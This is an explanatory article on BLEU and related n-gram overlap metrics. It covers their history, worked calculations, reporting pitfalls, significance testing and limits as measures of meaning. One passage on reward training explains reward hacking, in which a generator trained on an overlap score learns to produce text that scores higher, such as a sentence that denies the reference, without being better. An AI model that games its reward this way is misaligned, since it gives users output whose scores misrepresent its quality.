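# BLEU and n-gram overlap as measures of sentence meaning and as training objectives

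## What n-gram overlap is, and what it stands in for

BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", is a method of scoring machine translation. A program counts the short word sequences that a machine's translation shares with human translations of the same text, and turns the counts into a number between 0 and 1. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues described the method in *Bleu*, a 2001 IBM research report. They called it an "understudy" because they wanted a cheap stand-in for human judges.

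Similar metrics soon followed, including ROUGE, for summaries, and chrF, which counts runs of characters. Developers now apply these metrics to image captions, computer code and chatbot answers, and some train systems to score higher on them. BLEU itself is still in daily use. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found BLEU in 81.5% of those on machine translation.

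### Counting shared sequences

A professional translator renders a sentence as "the doctor saw the patient this morning", and a machine translates the same sentence as "the doctor saw a patient today". The professional's translation is the *reference* and the machine's is the *candidate*. A *token* is the unit the scoring program counts, which can be a word, a punctuation mark or, in many systems, a piece of a word. Here every token is a word, so the reference has seven tokens and the candidate has six. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive tokens. A single token is a unigram, a run of two is a bigram, and a run of three is a trigram.

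The two sentences share four unigrams: "the", "doctor", "saw" and "patient". *Precision* is the share of the candidate that also occurs in the reference, here four tokens out of six. *Recall* is the share of the reference that also occurs in the candidate, here four out of seven. Among bigrams, only "the doctor" and "doctor saw" match, so precision drops to two out of five and recall to two out of six. An *overlap score* is any score a program computes from the words or n-grams two texts share.

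A human reader would say the machine did fairly well. "A patient" is vaguer than "the patient", and "today" is vaguer than "this morning", but most of the message is there. The program only matches strings, so it gives "today" the same credit it would give an unrelated word such as "banana" in the same place.

### What human judges cost

Before BLEU, people rated translations by hand, usually for *adequacy* (how much of the original's meaning the translation keeps) and *fluency* (how well it reads in its own language). These were earlier called fidelity and intelligibility.

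In the early 1990s the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was funding three rival machine translation projects and needed to compare them. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes how the agency's evaluators first had a panel of professional translators grade machine output on a scale adapted from one for human translators. The evaluators gave this up because they could hardly ever get enough experts in a given language pair for a week or more, and the experts they did get struggled to agree.

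The evaluators split the job into parts that any literate English speaker could do. For adequacy, they cut a professional translation into fragments, usually shorter than a sentence, and asked judges how much of the information in each fragment appeared in the machine's output. For fluency, the same judges read the machine's sentences without the professional version and decided whether they were good English.

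This was easier to staff but still a big undertaking. In the January 1994 round, 30 evaluators worked through 500 translations in a day, making an average of 769 judgments each. White and colleagues also found that factors other than the translation systems had significant effects on the scores: the evaluator, the text, its subject and its position in the sequence.

The ARPA evaluators gave both ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which prepares language data for research, also chose five-point scales for its ratings. Its *Linguistic Data Annotation Specification* (2002) defines the points as follows.

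| Score | Fluency: the translation is | Adequacy: share of the reference's meaning that it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Flawless English | All |
| 4 | Good English | Most |
| 3 | Non-native English | Much |
| 2 | Disfluent English | Little |
| 1 | Incomprehensible | None |

Judges were to go with their intuition and spend at most 30 seconds on average on both ratings together. The material was 200 Arabic and Chinese news stories in several translations each, a total of 13,148 segments (a segment is roughly a sentence). Rating a one-fifth sample took each judge about 22 hours, so one person would need about 110 hours to rate everything once, and LDC wanted at least two judges for every story. When a developer changed a system, judges had to rate its new output.

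To rate adequacy, judges compared the translation with an English reference rather than with the Arabic or Chinese original, which most of them presumably could not read. The reference was therefore standing in for the original before anyone automated the scoring. IBM proposed replacing the person who compared the two English texts.

Besides the cost of human evaluation, IBM objected that its results were hard to compare. In *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, a joint paper with the research organization MITRE, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues called comparing one human evaluation with another "a fool's errand". Committees and texts change, and nobody can say whether a 4 on a five-point scale means the same as a 6 on a seven-point one. An n-gram count, by contrast, comes out the same every time if everyone counts in the same way.

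### Closeness in place of a judge

BLEU assumes that a machine translation is better the closer it is to what professional translators wrote, so it needs a set of reference translations and a numerical measure of closeness. Papineni explains the motive in *Machine Translation Evaluation*. Developers need to test constantly to weed out bad ideas, and human ratings of last month's system don't help them judge this month's. BLEU moves the human work from judges to translators, who do it once, and scoring another system then takes seconds.

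Prices from 2007 illustrate this trade. *Linguistic Resources in Support of Various Evaluation Metrics*, by Cieri, Strassel and colleagues, puts the cost of a reference translation at about $0.25 a word, with six to eight weeks for a batch of some 100,000 words. Assessors earned about $11 an hour and needed about one minute per segment to rate fluency and two to rate adequacy. For a 25-word segment, one reference therefore cost $6.25, while having two assessors rate one system's output cost $1.10. Because references can be reused for every system, one reference becomes cheaper than the assessors at the sixth system, and four references at the twenty-third, excluding the cost of coordinators. A team that tests a new version every day would reach either point within a month.

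The IBM group looked for a model in speech recognition, where *word error rate* had driven progress for over a decade. Word error rate is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the system's output into the correct transcript, divided by the number of words in that transcript. This works because a recording has essentially one correct transcript. Papineni remarks that word error rate would be sufficient for translation too if a sentence had only one correct translation.

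But a sentence can be worded correctly in many ways. "This morning the doctor saw the patient" is as good as the reference above. Two words have moved from the end to the front, so the word error rate counts two deletions and two insertions, which is four errors in seven words, or 57%. N-gram counts penalize this change of order much less because it keeps the phrases whole. All seven of the candidate's tokens occur in the reference, and so do five of its six bigrams.

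N-gram overlap gives no credit for a synonym that is missing from the references. IBM relied on several references to allow for different word choices, so that a candidate with "examined" might match one translator's version even if another had written "saw". Papineni and colleagues point out that several references also complicate recall, because a good translation uses only one of the available wordings and a translation that included them all would be bad. BLEU therefore uses precision, with a separate penalty for output that is too short.

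### What a user of the score takes on trust

Anyone who takes a higher overlap score to mean a better translation assumes that shared word sequences indicate shared wording, that shared wording indicates shared meaning, and that shared meaning indicates quality.

Shared sequences are not always good evidence of shared wording. Nearly any two English sentences of some length share "the", so a few matching unigrams are weak evidence that the machine and the translator chose the same words. Long matches are better evidence, but they can come from different parts of the references. Papineni writes that high-scoring candidates tend to splice together snippets of the references, and counting matches does not test whether those snippets belong together.

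Using n-gram overlap to measure meaning depends mainly on the assumption that similar wording indicates similar meaning. The candidate "the doctor saw no patient this morning" shares six of its seven tokens with the reference, while "the doctor saw a patient today" shares four of six. The first candidate also has higher bigram and trigram precision, yet it denies what the reference asserts. Conversely, a candidate that shares no words with any reference scores 0 however good it is. How often either failure happens depends on the material. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) identifies the link between word overlap and adequacy as the core assumption of BLEU and chrF, and doubts that this assumption suits Classical Chinese, where faithful translations can differ a great deal in phrasing.

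Shared meaning indicates quality only if the reference is itself good. Papineni said that BLEU assumes fluent and faithful references. This was easy to accept in 2001, when professional translators were far better than machines, but it has become much harder to accept. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, has had expert raters mark errors in the human references as well as in the machine output. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) re-examined these ratings in *REBEAL*. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, the best machine system beat the human reference in all three pairs. The share of reference segments with at least one marked error ranged from 19% to 87%, depending on the language pair. Many of those errors are surely small, but a system loses credit when it correctly translates something the reference got wrong.

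Some references no longer come from people. For its 2026 evaluation task, WMT (2026) announced that any references would be machine output, either corrected by people or selected automatically, and it still listed BLEU among the baseline scores. Ten language pairs had no human reference. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, built substitutes for these and six other pairs. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, three neural networks scored the results without a reference, and a program picked one translation for each document. An early version of the program chose 154 translations that a language identifier flagged as being in the wrong language, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. (Nine of the flags were false alarms over Indonesian.) A penalty for the wrong language removed them all. Human raters later rated the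 finished references level with the strongest competing systems in some language pairs and up to 17 points below them, on a 100-point scale, in others. BLEU against such a reference measures closeness to another machine's translation, not to a human translation as originally intended.

Papers often don't say which quality an automatic score is supposed to indicate. Yang and colleagues hand-checked 183 mentions of automatic scores in a sample of 50 papers. Depending on the annotator, only 21% to 36% of the mentions named the quality the score was measuring. In the rest, a reader cannot tell whether the score stands for adequacy, fluency or something vaguer.

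Two newer kinds of scorer replace n-gram counting. A *learned metric*, such as COMET or BLEURT, is a neural network that scores text, often after training on human ratings. An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to rate or compare texts. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025) explains that either kind can work with a reference, or without one by comparing the candidate with the original. LLM judges have spread fast. Yang and colleagues found them in 46% of the 2025 papers, and human evaluation in 43%. LLM judges can also give the older pair of ratings, fluency and adequacy. For *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model, the developers had an LLM judge rate the two separately and then averaged the scores, which agreed slightly better with human ratings.

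### Imitating references and raising a reward

Developers also use references and scores to train text generators, in two quite different ways. A generator writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program uses those probabilities to pick the next token.

Training by imitation, or *maximum likelihood*, trains the generator to reproduce the reference. The generator receives the original sentence and the start of the reference, say "the doctor", and the training procedure adjusts it to make the reference's next token, "saw", more probable. Because probabilities add up to one, other tokens become less probable, likely including "examined", even though it would have been a fine choice. The procedure repeats this for each token in millions of sentences. The generator always continues from the translator's words rather than its own,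 and the procedure never scores a finished translation.

In reward training, the generator writes a whole translation by itself. A scorer then assigns the finished text a number, the *reward*, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-reward outputs more probable. The reward can be BLEU, a learned metric, or the output of a *reward model*, a network trained on people's preferences between texts. If the scorer rates "examined" as highly as "saw", writing "examined" doesn't lower the reward. Training can also proceed without reference translations if the scorer doesn't need them.

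A closely related approach trains on preferences between whole outputs rather than on an explicit score. One such method, Direct Quality Optimization, appears in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*. It uses a learned model of translation quality, instead of people, to choose the preferred outputs.

When a model is trained by imitation, the overlap score isn't used in training, and a developer computes it afterwards to evaluate the result. When the score is the reward, training favours whatever raises it. With n-gram precision as the reward, "the doctor saw no patient this morning" scores higher than "the doctor saw a patient today", so training would make the false sentence more probable. Researchers call this *reward hacking* because the reward goes up without the improvement its designers wanted it to measure.

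## How to compute BLEU and report it so that scores can be compared

BLEU combines n-gram precisions, for lengths of one to four tokens, with a penalty for short output. It is easy to compute by hand for a single sentence, but published scores are harder to compare because they depend on settings that many papers leave out.

### The calculation step by step

A scoring program first splits the candidate and the references into tokens. Punctuation marks usually become separate tokens, so that "Florida" before a full stop can match "Florida" mid-sentence. The program needs to split the candidate and the references the same way, because a correct word would count as an error if the full stop were split off in only one of them.

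The program then counts matches separately for each n. A plain count would reward a candidate for repeating a common word. IBM's original report on BLEU gives the example of a candidate that consists of the word "the" seven times, with the references "the cat is on the mat" and "there is a cat on the mat". All seven tokens occur in a reference, so plain unigram precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore *clips* the counts, crediting an n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference where it is most frequent. The first reference has "the" twice and the second has it once, so the candidate gets credit for two. To get the *clipped precision*, the program divides the clipped matches by the number of all the candidate's n-grams of that length, which gives 2/7 here.

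BLEU then combines the four precisions, p₁ to p₄, by taking their geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product. IBM stopped at four because that maximum agreed best with English-speaking judges. Precision falls steeply as n grows, since a 4-gram match needs four right tokens in a row, and in an arithmetic mean the large unigram precision would outweigh the small 4-gram precision. In a geometric mean, equal proportional changes have equal effects, so doubling p₄ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the score as much as doubling p₁ from 0.4 to 0.8. If any of the four precisions is zero, the score is zero, so a candidate can't score just by containing the right words in a jumbled order.

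Precision alone would still favour a system that translates only the parts it is sure of. The *brevity penalty*, BP, blocks this. Let c be the length of the candidate in tokens and r the length of the reference that comes closest to it. Then

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP}\cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \mathrm{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

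At equal lengths the exponent is zero and BP is 1. Output that is 10% too short loses about a tenth of its score, and output that is half the reference length loses 63%. BLEU has no separate penalty for long output because the extra tokens already lower the precisions. Papineni and colleagues chose the closest reference length so that a short candidate would not be penalized if one of the translators was equally brief. With references of 12, 15 and 17 words, for example, a 12-word candidate is not penalized. Some older scoring scripts used the shortest reference instead.

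Some of these parts matter more than others. In *BLEU Deconstructed*, Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) changed them one at a time and measured how closely the resulting rankings of single sentences agreed with those of human judges. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, a smoothed version of standard BLEU reached 0.212. It reached 0.210 without clipping and 0.188 without the brevity penalty. Clipping probably matters so little because longer n-grams also penalize repeated words. For example, "the the" occurs in neither reference above, so the seven-word candidate has a bigram precision of zero, and therefore a BLEU of zero, with or without clipping. Replacing the geometric mean with an ordinary average raised agreement slightly on single sentences, to 0.229, and made almost no difference over whole test sets.

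### One sentence worked in full

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) uses a sentence from a 2005 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to show how many scrambled versions of it get the same score. The sentence is also a good example for showing how to calculate BLEU.

The machine's sentence, "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ...", has 18 tokens, counting punctuation marks. The first of its four references is "Orejuela appeared calm as he was led to the American plane which will take ..." Every n-gram that the machine's sentence shares with the other three references also appears in the first, so the first is enough for finding the matches.

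| n | Matches | n-grams in the candidate | Precision | What matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 18 | 0.83 | Everything except "when", "taken" and one comma |
| 2 | 10 | 17 | 0.59 | "appeared calm", "he was", "to the", "the American", "American plane", "which will", "to Miami", "Miami ,", ", Florida", "Florida ." |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 0.31 | "to the American", "the American plane", "to Miami ,", "Miami , Florida", ", Florida ." |
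| 4 | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | "to the American plane", "to Miami , Florida", "Miami , Florida ." |

The candidate has two commas and no reference has more than one, so the program clips the comma count to one. It counts both uses of "to" as matches because the first reference also has two.

The product of 15/18, 10/17, 5/16 and 3/15 is 0.0306, and its fourth root is 0.418. The references are 20, 18, 22 and 22 tokens long. One of them has the same length as the candidate, 18 tokens, so there is no brevity penalty and BLEU is 0.42. Most papers report BLEU multiplied by 100, which here gives 42 or 41.8, and call a difference of 0.01 one "point".

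Small differences in set-up change the score a lot. With only the first reference, the matches stay the same, but r rises to 20, the penalty is 0.89, and BLEU drops to 0.37. With only the fourth reference, which has "seemed quite calm" and "Miami in Florida", just 11 unigrams, 6 bigrams, 2 trigrams and one 4-gram match, and BLEU is 0.16. The count above ignores capitalization. A case-sensitive program would not match "Appeared" with "appeared", so it would lose one unigram match and one bigram match, lowering BLEU from 0.42 to 0.40.

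The same sentence also shows how the brevity penalty prevents a system from scoring well by outputting only a short fragment. Suppose a system output only the last five tokens, "to Miami, Florida." (counting the comma and period). Every n-gram in that fragment occurs in a reference, so all four precisions are 1. But r is still 18, so the brevity penalty, and therefore the BLEU score, is exp(1 − 18/5), or about 0.07.

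### Why BLEU needs a whole test set

To compute the BLEU of a test set, the program finds matches sentence by sentence, then adds up the clipped matches and the n-gram totals over the whole set before dividing. It also adds up the lengths, using the length of the closest reference for each sentence, and computes one brevity penalty at the end. Papineni and colleagues computed the penalty over the whole set to leave some freedom in the length of individual sentences. Popular descriptions often wrongly present the BLEU of a test set as the average of its sentence scores.

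A test set of two sentences shows the difference between averaging sentence scores and pooling counts. The first is the Orejuela sentence, with its BLEU of 0.42. The second is the candidate "the doctor saw a patient today" with the reference "the doctor saw the patient this morning". It matches 4 of 6 unigrams, 2 of 5 bigrams, 1 of 4 trigrams and none of its 3 4-grams, so its BLEU is 0. The average of the two scores is 0.21. The pooled precisions are 19/24, 12/22, 6/20 and 3/18, the pooled lengths are 24 and 25, and BLEU comes to 0.37. Averaging ignores the seven matches in the doctor sentence because it has no 4-gram match, whereas pooling counts them. Pooling also gives long sentences more weight than short ones.

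Zeros like this are common. A good sentence of six or eight words can easily differ from its reference at every fourth word, and a sentence of three tokens has no 4-grams at all. People who want a BLEU for single sentences therefore use *smoothing*, which replaces zero counts with something small. SacreBLEU, a widely used scoring program, offers three methods. They give the doctor sentence these scores, including a brevity penalty of 0.85:

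| Smoothing | Precisions for n = 1 to 4 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4/6, 2/5, 1/4, 0/3 | 0 |
| Floor: a zero count becomes 0.1 | 4/6, 2/5, 1/4, 0.1/3 | 0.18 |
| Exponential (the default): the first zero count becomes 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on | 4/6, 2/5, 1/4, 0.5/3 | 0.27 |
| Add-one: matches and totals rise by 1 for n above 1 | 4/6, 3/6, 2/5, 1/4 | 0.36 |

One smoothing method can give the same sentence twice the BLEU score that another does, so a sentence-level score means little unless its author names the method. Omitting smoothing doesn't solve the problem. Song and colleagues found that unsmoothed BLEU agreed so poorly with human rankings of single sentences that they left it out of their results. Smoothing hardly matters on a test set of a few thousand sentences, because the set as a whole has plenty of 4-gram matches and so no zero count to smooth.

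### Settings that change the score

Different implementations of BLEU can give the same translations substantially different scores. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, measured these differences by repeatedly scoring one online translation system's output on WMT's 2017 test sets, each time processing the output and the references together in a different way. The translations are the same in every row of this selection from his results.

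| Processing | German to English | English to Russian | English to Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common tokenizer, run by the user | 31.2 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| The same, with compounds such as "rich-text" split in two | 31.7 | 33.3 | 22.6 |
| The same tokenizer, with rare words replaced by a placeholder | 31.4 | 33.8 | 25.4 |
| WMT's own tokenizer | 33.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| WMT's own tokenizer, ignoring case | 34.2 | 32.8 | 22.4 |

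With the placeholder row excluded, tokenization alone changed case-sensitive scores by 0.5 to 1.8 points, depending on the language pair, and by about 1 point on average. Post remarks that many papers claimed smaller gains than that for a new method. WMT's tokenizer raises the score by 1.8 points for German to English but lowers it by 1.3 for English to Russian, so a reader can't correct for the difference with a constant.

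The placeholder row shows a hypothetical mistake that is easy to make. Many systems of the time had a limited vocabulary and replaced rare words with a single placeholder token. If a developer's scripts do the same to the reference, the placeholders in the output and the reference match each other and the score goes up, by more than 3 points for Finnish. Post admits that an early version of his own scripts processed the references by mistake, which shifted his scores by half a point.

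Newer systems have the same problem. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reports a BLEU score of 25.5 for a Japanese–English system from 2020, computed in the standard way. With a more aggressive tokenizer and uniform punctuation, the same output scored 27.8, and a Chinese–English system's score rose from 36.6 to 39.5. The character-based chrF score barely changed, from 0.536 to 0.541 and from 0.653 to 0.659, because it depends much less on token boundaries. The effect on BLEU can be drastic in languages written without spaces. A Japanese example in SacreBLEU's documentation scores 2.1 with the default tokenizer and 14.5 with one made for Japanese, and SacreBLEU doesn't detect the language automatically.

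Authors often don't say which settings they used. Post checked seven influential papers and couldn't determine the settings used in four, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Some papers label a score "tokenized" or "detokenized" BLEU, which is confusing because every BLEU computation splits both the system output and the references into tokens. "Tokenized" means that the user split the references with a tool of their own choice, and "detokenized" means that the scoring program split them in its own fixed way.

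Post wrote SacreBLEU so that users would not handle the references themselves. It takes plain text, downloads the references of standard test sets, applies WMT's tokenization and prints a *signature* that records the settings. In a current signature, `nrefs:1` means that there was one reference per sentence, `case:mixed` that capitalization counted, and `tok:13a` that the program used WMT's tokenizer. Other entries give the smoothing method, the program's version, and whether it used all four n-gram lengths even for very short texts. After the signature, the program prints the score and its components. In the SacreBLEU documentation's example, the score is 20.8, the precisions are 54.4, 26.6, 14.9 and 8.7 percent, the brevity penalty is 1, and the output has 62,880 tokens against 61,287 in the references. Because the brevity penalty is 1, the score is simply the fourth root of the product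 of the four precisions. The components are worth publishing with the score because they help readers see whether a low score comes from wrong words or from short output.

The signature in Post's 2018 version also named the test set and the language pair. The current one doesn't, so scores on different test sets can have identical signatures. Authors therefore have to state the test set separately, and sometimes its version as well. The WMT 2014 English–German test set, a standard benchmark for many years, has two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, because the organizers removed about a tenth of the data during the evaluation and restored it afterwards.

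*TensorBLEU* (2025), which presents a fast BLEU for training, still describes SacreBLEU as the gold standard for scores in publications. But researchers were slow to adopt it. Marie and colleagues annotated 769 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them, and 74.3% used no other metric and no human evaluation. Nearly 40% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 compared their results with scores copied from earlier work, and many of these papers did not use SacreBLEU.

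Even when BLEU is computed identically, a comparison can be unfair if the systems were trained on different data. Developers commonly drop very long sentences from the training data but rarely mention it in their papers. When Marie and colleagues lowered the length limit from 120 tokens to 60, their English–German system's BLEU score fell from 30.9 to 26.6. Researchers who compare a new method with a score copied from another paper may be measuring this kind of difference in the data. In 2019 and 2020, 38.5% of the surveyed papers drew conclusions about a method by comparing systems that had used different data.

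### Why 30 on one test set is not 30 on another

Even with identical settings, a BLEU score can be interpreted only in relation to its test set. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, used a Spanish–English system to translate 30,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament. The system scored 28.9 overall, but its scores ranged from 21 to 37 when he divided the text into 100 blocks of 300 consecutive sentences. Neighbouring sentences share a topic and a speaker, so a block can be easy or hard throughout. When Koehn drew each sample of 300 from across the whole corpus, the range narrowed to between 27 and 31. Scores on test sets from different sources, such as news and medical leaflets, can differ much more than scores on two blocks of parliamentary debate.

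The number of references also affects the score. Extra references can add matches but never remove them, and they provide more reference lengths for the brevity penalty. WMT's 2017 English–Finnish set has two references, and Post scored one system at 22.04 with one of them and at 25.25 with both. Some NIST sets for Arabic and Chinese have four, so scores in the high 40s and low 50s became normal there. A reader who compares these scores without knowing how many references were used might conclude that machines translate Arabic far better than Finnish.

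References also differ in style. Translators tend to follow the word order and phrasing of the original, which produces slightly foreign language that linguists call *translationese*. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, suspected that such references favour machine output that also follows the original closely. They had professional linguists paraphrase the references of WMT's 2019 English–German test set. A first trial produced only minor edits, so they then asked the linguists to reword as much as possible without changing the meaning.

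Scores were much lower with the paraphrased references, but the ranking of the systems was closer to the human raters' ranking. Facebook's system, which the raters had placed first, fell from 43.6 to 15.1. With the ordinary references, it came sixth of the seven best, and Microsoft Research Asia's system, which the raters had placed fourth, led with 46.0. With the paraphrases, Facebook's system came first and Microsoft Research Asia's scored 14.2. Across all 22 systems, agreement with the human ranking, on the scale that Song and colleagues also used, rose from 0.72 to 0.79. On the 2018 test set, it rose from 0.75 to 0.91.

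The matching n-grams suggest that this happened because stock phrases no longer matched, so a larger share of the score depended on content. The 4-gram that Facebook's output most often shared with the ordinary references was the German for ", he said.", including the comma and full stop, which matched 28 times. With the paraphrases, the most frequent matches were phrases such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" and "7.5 magnitude earthquake", which carry some of the news content.

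Freitag and colleagues also compared three versions of a system that human raters had put in a clear order. With the ordinary references, BLEU was highest for the version the raters liked least, at 39.4 against 34.6 and 37.9 for the other two. With the paraphrased references, BLEU matched the raters' order, at 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9 from least to most liked. Gaps of 0.2 points on 1,997 sentences could well be chance, so this result is weak evidence on its own. The paraphrases' better agreement with human ratings across all systems in two different years is stronger evidence.

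Their results give less support to IBM's idea of covering different word choices with several references. Two professional translations used together gave an agreement of 0.75, while the second alone gave 0.76. Translators who follow the source text closely share the same bias, and adding a paraphrase to ordinary references hardly changes which n-grams match. Raters also scored the paraphrases lower for adequacy, at 81.8 out of 100 compared with 85.3 for the translations they were based on, although Freitag and colleagues suspect that raters find a freely worded translation harder to judge.

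BLEU scores are comparable when the source sentences, references and signature are all the same. Otherwise, an excellent system can score 15 while a worse one scores 45.

### Testing whether a difference is more than luck

Even when two BLEU scores are comparable, a small difference between them, such as 26.7 against 26.6, may be due to chance in which sentences were in the test set. BLEU is not an average of sentence scores, so the textbook formula for an average's margin of error doesn't apply. Koehn instead used *bootstrap resampling*, which simulates other test sets by drawing sentences from the existing one.

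A program draws 300 sentences at random from a test set of 300, putting each one back after drawing it, so some sentences appear more than once and others not at all. It computes BLEU for this artificial test set and repeats the process 1,000 times. It then discards the 25 lowest and 25 highest scores, and the range of the remaining scores is a 95% confidence interval. To compare two systems, the program scores their existing translations on each artificial test set and counts how often each system scores higher. If one system scores higher on at least 95% of the test sets, the difference is significant at the 95% level. This *paired* version is more useful because hard sentences lower both systems' scores, so their effect largely cancels out.

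Koehn checked the method against his 30,000 sentences. For 100 samples of 300 sentences, the confidence interval contained the near-true score of 28.9 in 97 cases. He then compared systems that translated the same debates into English from different languages. The Spanish system was 2.0 points better than the Danish one on the full corpus. The paired test detected this difference in 65% of samples with 300 sentences, 96% with 600, and all of them with 3,000. The Portuguese system was only 0.5 points better than the Danish one. With 300 sentences, the test reached the correct conclusion in 12% of samples and the wrong one in 1%. With 3,000, it detected the difference in only 30%. Koehn warns that these rates depend on how similar the systems are, but a claimed gain of half a point on a test set of ordinary size still needs a significance test.

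SacreBLEU runs the paired bootstrap on request. It also offers *approximate randomization*, which swaps the two systems' translations of randomly chosen sentences and counts how often, in 10,000 trials, the difference in scores is as large as the real one. The scores of 26.6 and 26.7 come from its documentation. The probability of such a gap arising by chance is 0.31 by the bootstrap and 0.81 by randomization. These probabilities are far apart, but the difference in scores is not significant by either method.

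A large difference in BLEU may not be statistically significant either. Marie and colleagues took the output of the Japanese–English system and replaced its last sentence with a single token repeated 10,000 times, as a faulty program might do. Because BLEU pools its counts over the whole test set, the extra tokens increased the denominators, and the score fell from 25.5 to 18.7. The paired bootstrap found no significant difference. About 37% of bootstrap samples leave out any given sentence, and without the broken line the two outputs are identical, so the original could not score higher in 95% of the samples.

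Resampling accounts only for chance in the choice of test sentences. Two training runs of the same system from different random starting points will also score differently, so a developer who wants to credit a higher score to a new method should train it more than once. A significance test also requires the output of both systems, so it can't be run against a score copied from another paper.

In the survey by Marie and colleagues, the share of papers that tested for significance peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. Of the papers from 2019 and 2020, 38 (17.4%) relied on BLEU alone, copied some of the scores they compared, used neither SacreBLEU nor a significance test, and compared systems that had used different data.

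A significant difference in BLEU is one that would probably recur on similar sentences with similar references. In WMT's 2020 Japanese–English evaluation, the NiuTrans system scored 26.6 BLEU and the Tohoku-AIP-NTT system 25.5, a significant difference under the paired bootstrap. But Tohoku-AIP-NTT scored very slightly higher on chrF, and the human judges ranked it first.

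## What longer n-grams add, and how to choose among overlap scores

BLEU counts n-grams of up to four tokens because counts of single words don't capture word order. Suppose the reference is "the dog bit the man in the park". Candidate A, "the man bit the dog in the park", swaps the attacker and the victim. Candidate B, "a dog bit a man in the park", changes only two articles.

| n | Precision of A | Precision of B |
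|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8/8 | 6/8 |
| 2 | 5/7 | 4/7 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| 4 | 0/5 | 1/5 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.41 |

A contains exactly the reference's words, so its unigram precision is perfect. Its bigram precision is also higher than B's, because "the dog" and "the man" occur in the reference regardless of which one bites the other. A score that stopped at bigrams would therefore rank A first, even though A reverses the meaning. B has higher precision only for trigrams and longer n-grams. A's BLEU score of zero exaggerates the gap, since it comes from a single missing 4-gram match. With SacreBLEU's default smoothing, A scores 0.33, which is still below B.

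### How n-grams fix the order of words

Each n-gram in a sentence shares all but one of its tokens with the next, so a reader who has the full set can chain them together. Only "bit the" can follow "dog bit", because no other bigram in the reference starts with "bit". The bigram after that is ambiguous, because "the" occurs three times and could be followed by "dog", "man" or "park".

The reference's eight tokens have 6,720 different orders. Only one other order, "the man in the dog bit the park", has the same bigrams as the reference. No other order has the same trigrams, because no pair of adjacent tokens occurs twice in the reference.

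In general, a sentence's full set of n-grams determines the sentence if no run of n − 1 tokens repeats. Gabrys and Milenkovic (2018) give a short proof in *Unique Reconstruction of Coded Strings from Multiset Substring Spectra*. The sentence begins with the only n-gram whose first n − 1 tokens don't end another n-gram. From there, the last n − 1 tokens of each n-gram start at most one other n-gram, so there is only one way to continue.

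A repeated run doesn't always make the order ambiguous. "The dog bit the man" contains "the" twice, but its bigrams fit only one order. *Unique decodability of bigram counts by finite automata* (Kontorovich and Trachtenberg, 2011) gives an example with letters where repetition does cause ambiguity, since "katana" and "kanata" have the same bigrams.

The length needed depends on how often runs repeat, which depends on the length of the text and the size of the vocabulary. Proteins are built from about 20 kinds of amino acid. Hao, Xie and Zhang (2001), in *Compositional Representation of Protein Sequences and the Number of Eulerian Loops*, found that runs of five were enough to rebuild the overwhelming majority of proteins in a large database. Repeats are much more common with only two symbols. Gabrys and Milenkovic's bound guarantees that runs of 22 are enough to rebuild at least half of all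 strings of 1,024 zeros and ones. Sentences are short and draw on thousands of words, so 4-grams probably determine the word order of nearly all sentences.

### Why matching some of them is weaker evidence

The guarantee applies only to a candidate that matches every n-gram, which must be a copy of the reference. Real candidates match only some n-grams, and these determine much less of the sentence. The nonsense sentence "the man in the dog bit the park" matches all the unigrams and bigrams, four of six trigrams and two of five 4-grams. Its BLEU is 0.72, while the sensible candidate B gets only 0.41. The nonsense sentence scores higher because moving whole phrases breaks only the n-grams that span the joins, while changing two articles, as B does, breaks every n-gram that contains them.

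An n-gram also can't capture a relation between words too far apart to fit inside it. Suppose a sentence has two references, "nobody in the crowd outside the court believed him" and "everybody in the crowd outside the court doubted him". The candidate "nobody in the crowd outside the court doubted him" means the opposite of both. Yet each of its n-grams up to length four occurs in at least one reference, so its BLEU is 1. An n-gram would need at least eight words to contain both "nobody" and "doubted".

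Raising the limit to eight would create a different problem, because long matches are rare even between people who mean the same thing. In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) compared one person's caption for each image with captions by five other people. The human captions scored 0.66 on BLEU with unigrams alone and 0.22 with n-grams up to four. If the brevity penalty was close to 1, about 66% of the tokens matched but only 7% of the 4-grams. With 40 other captions to match, the share of matching 4-grams was still only about 22%.

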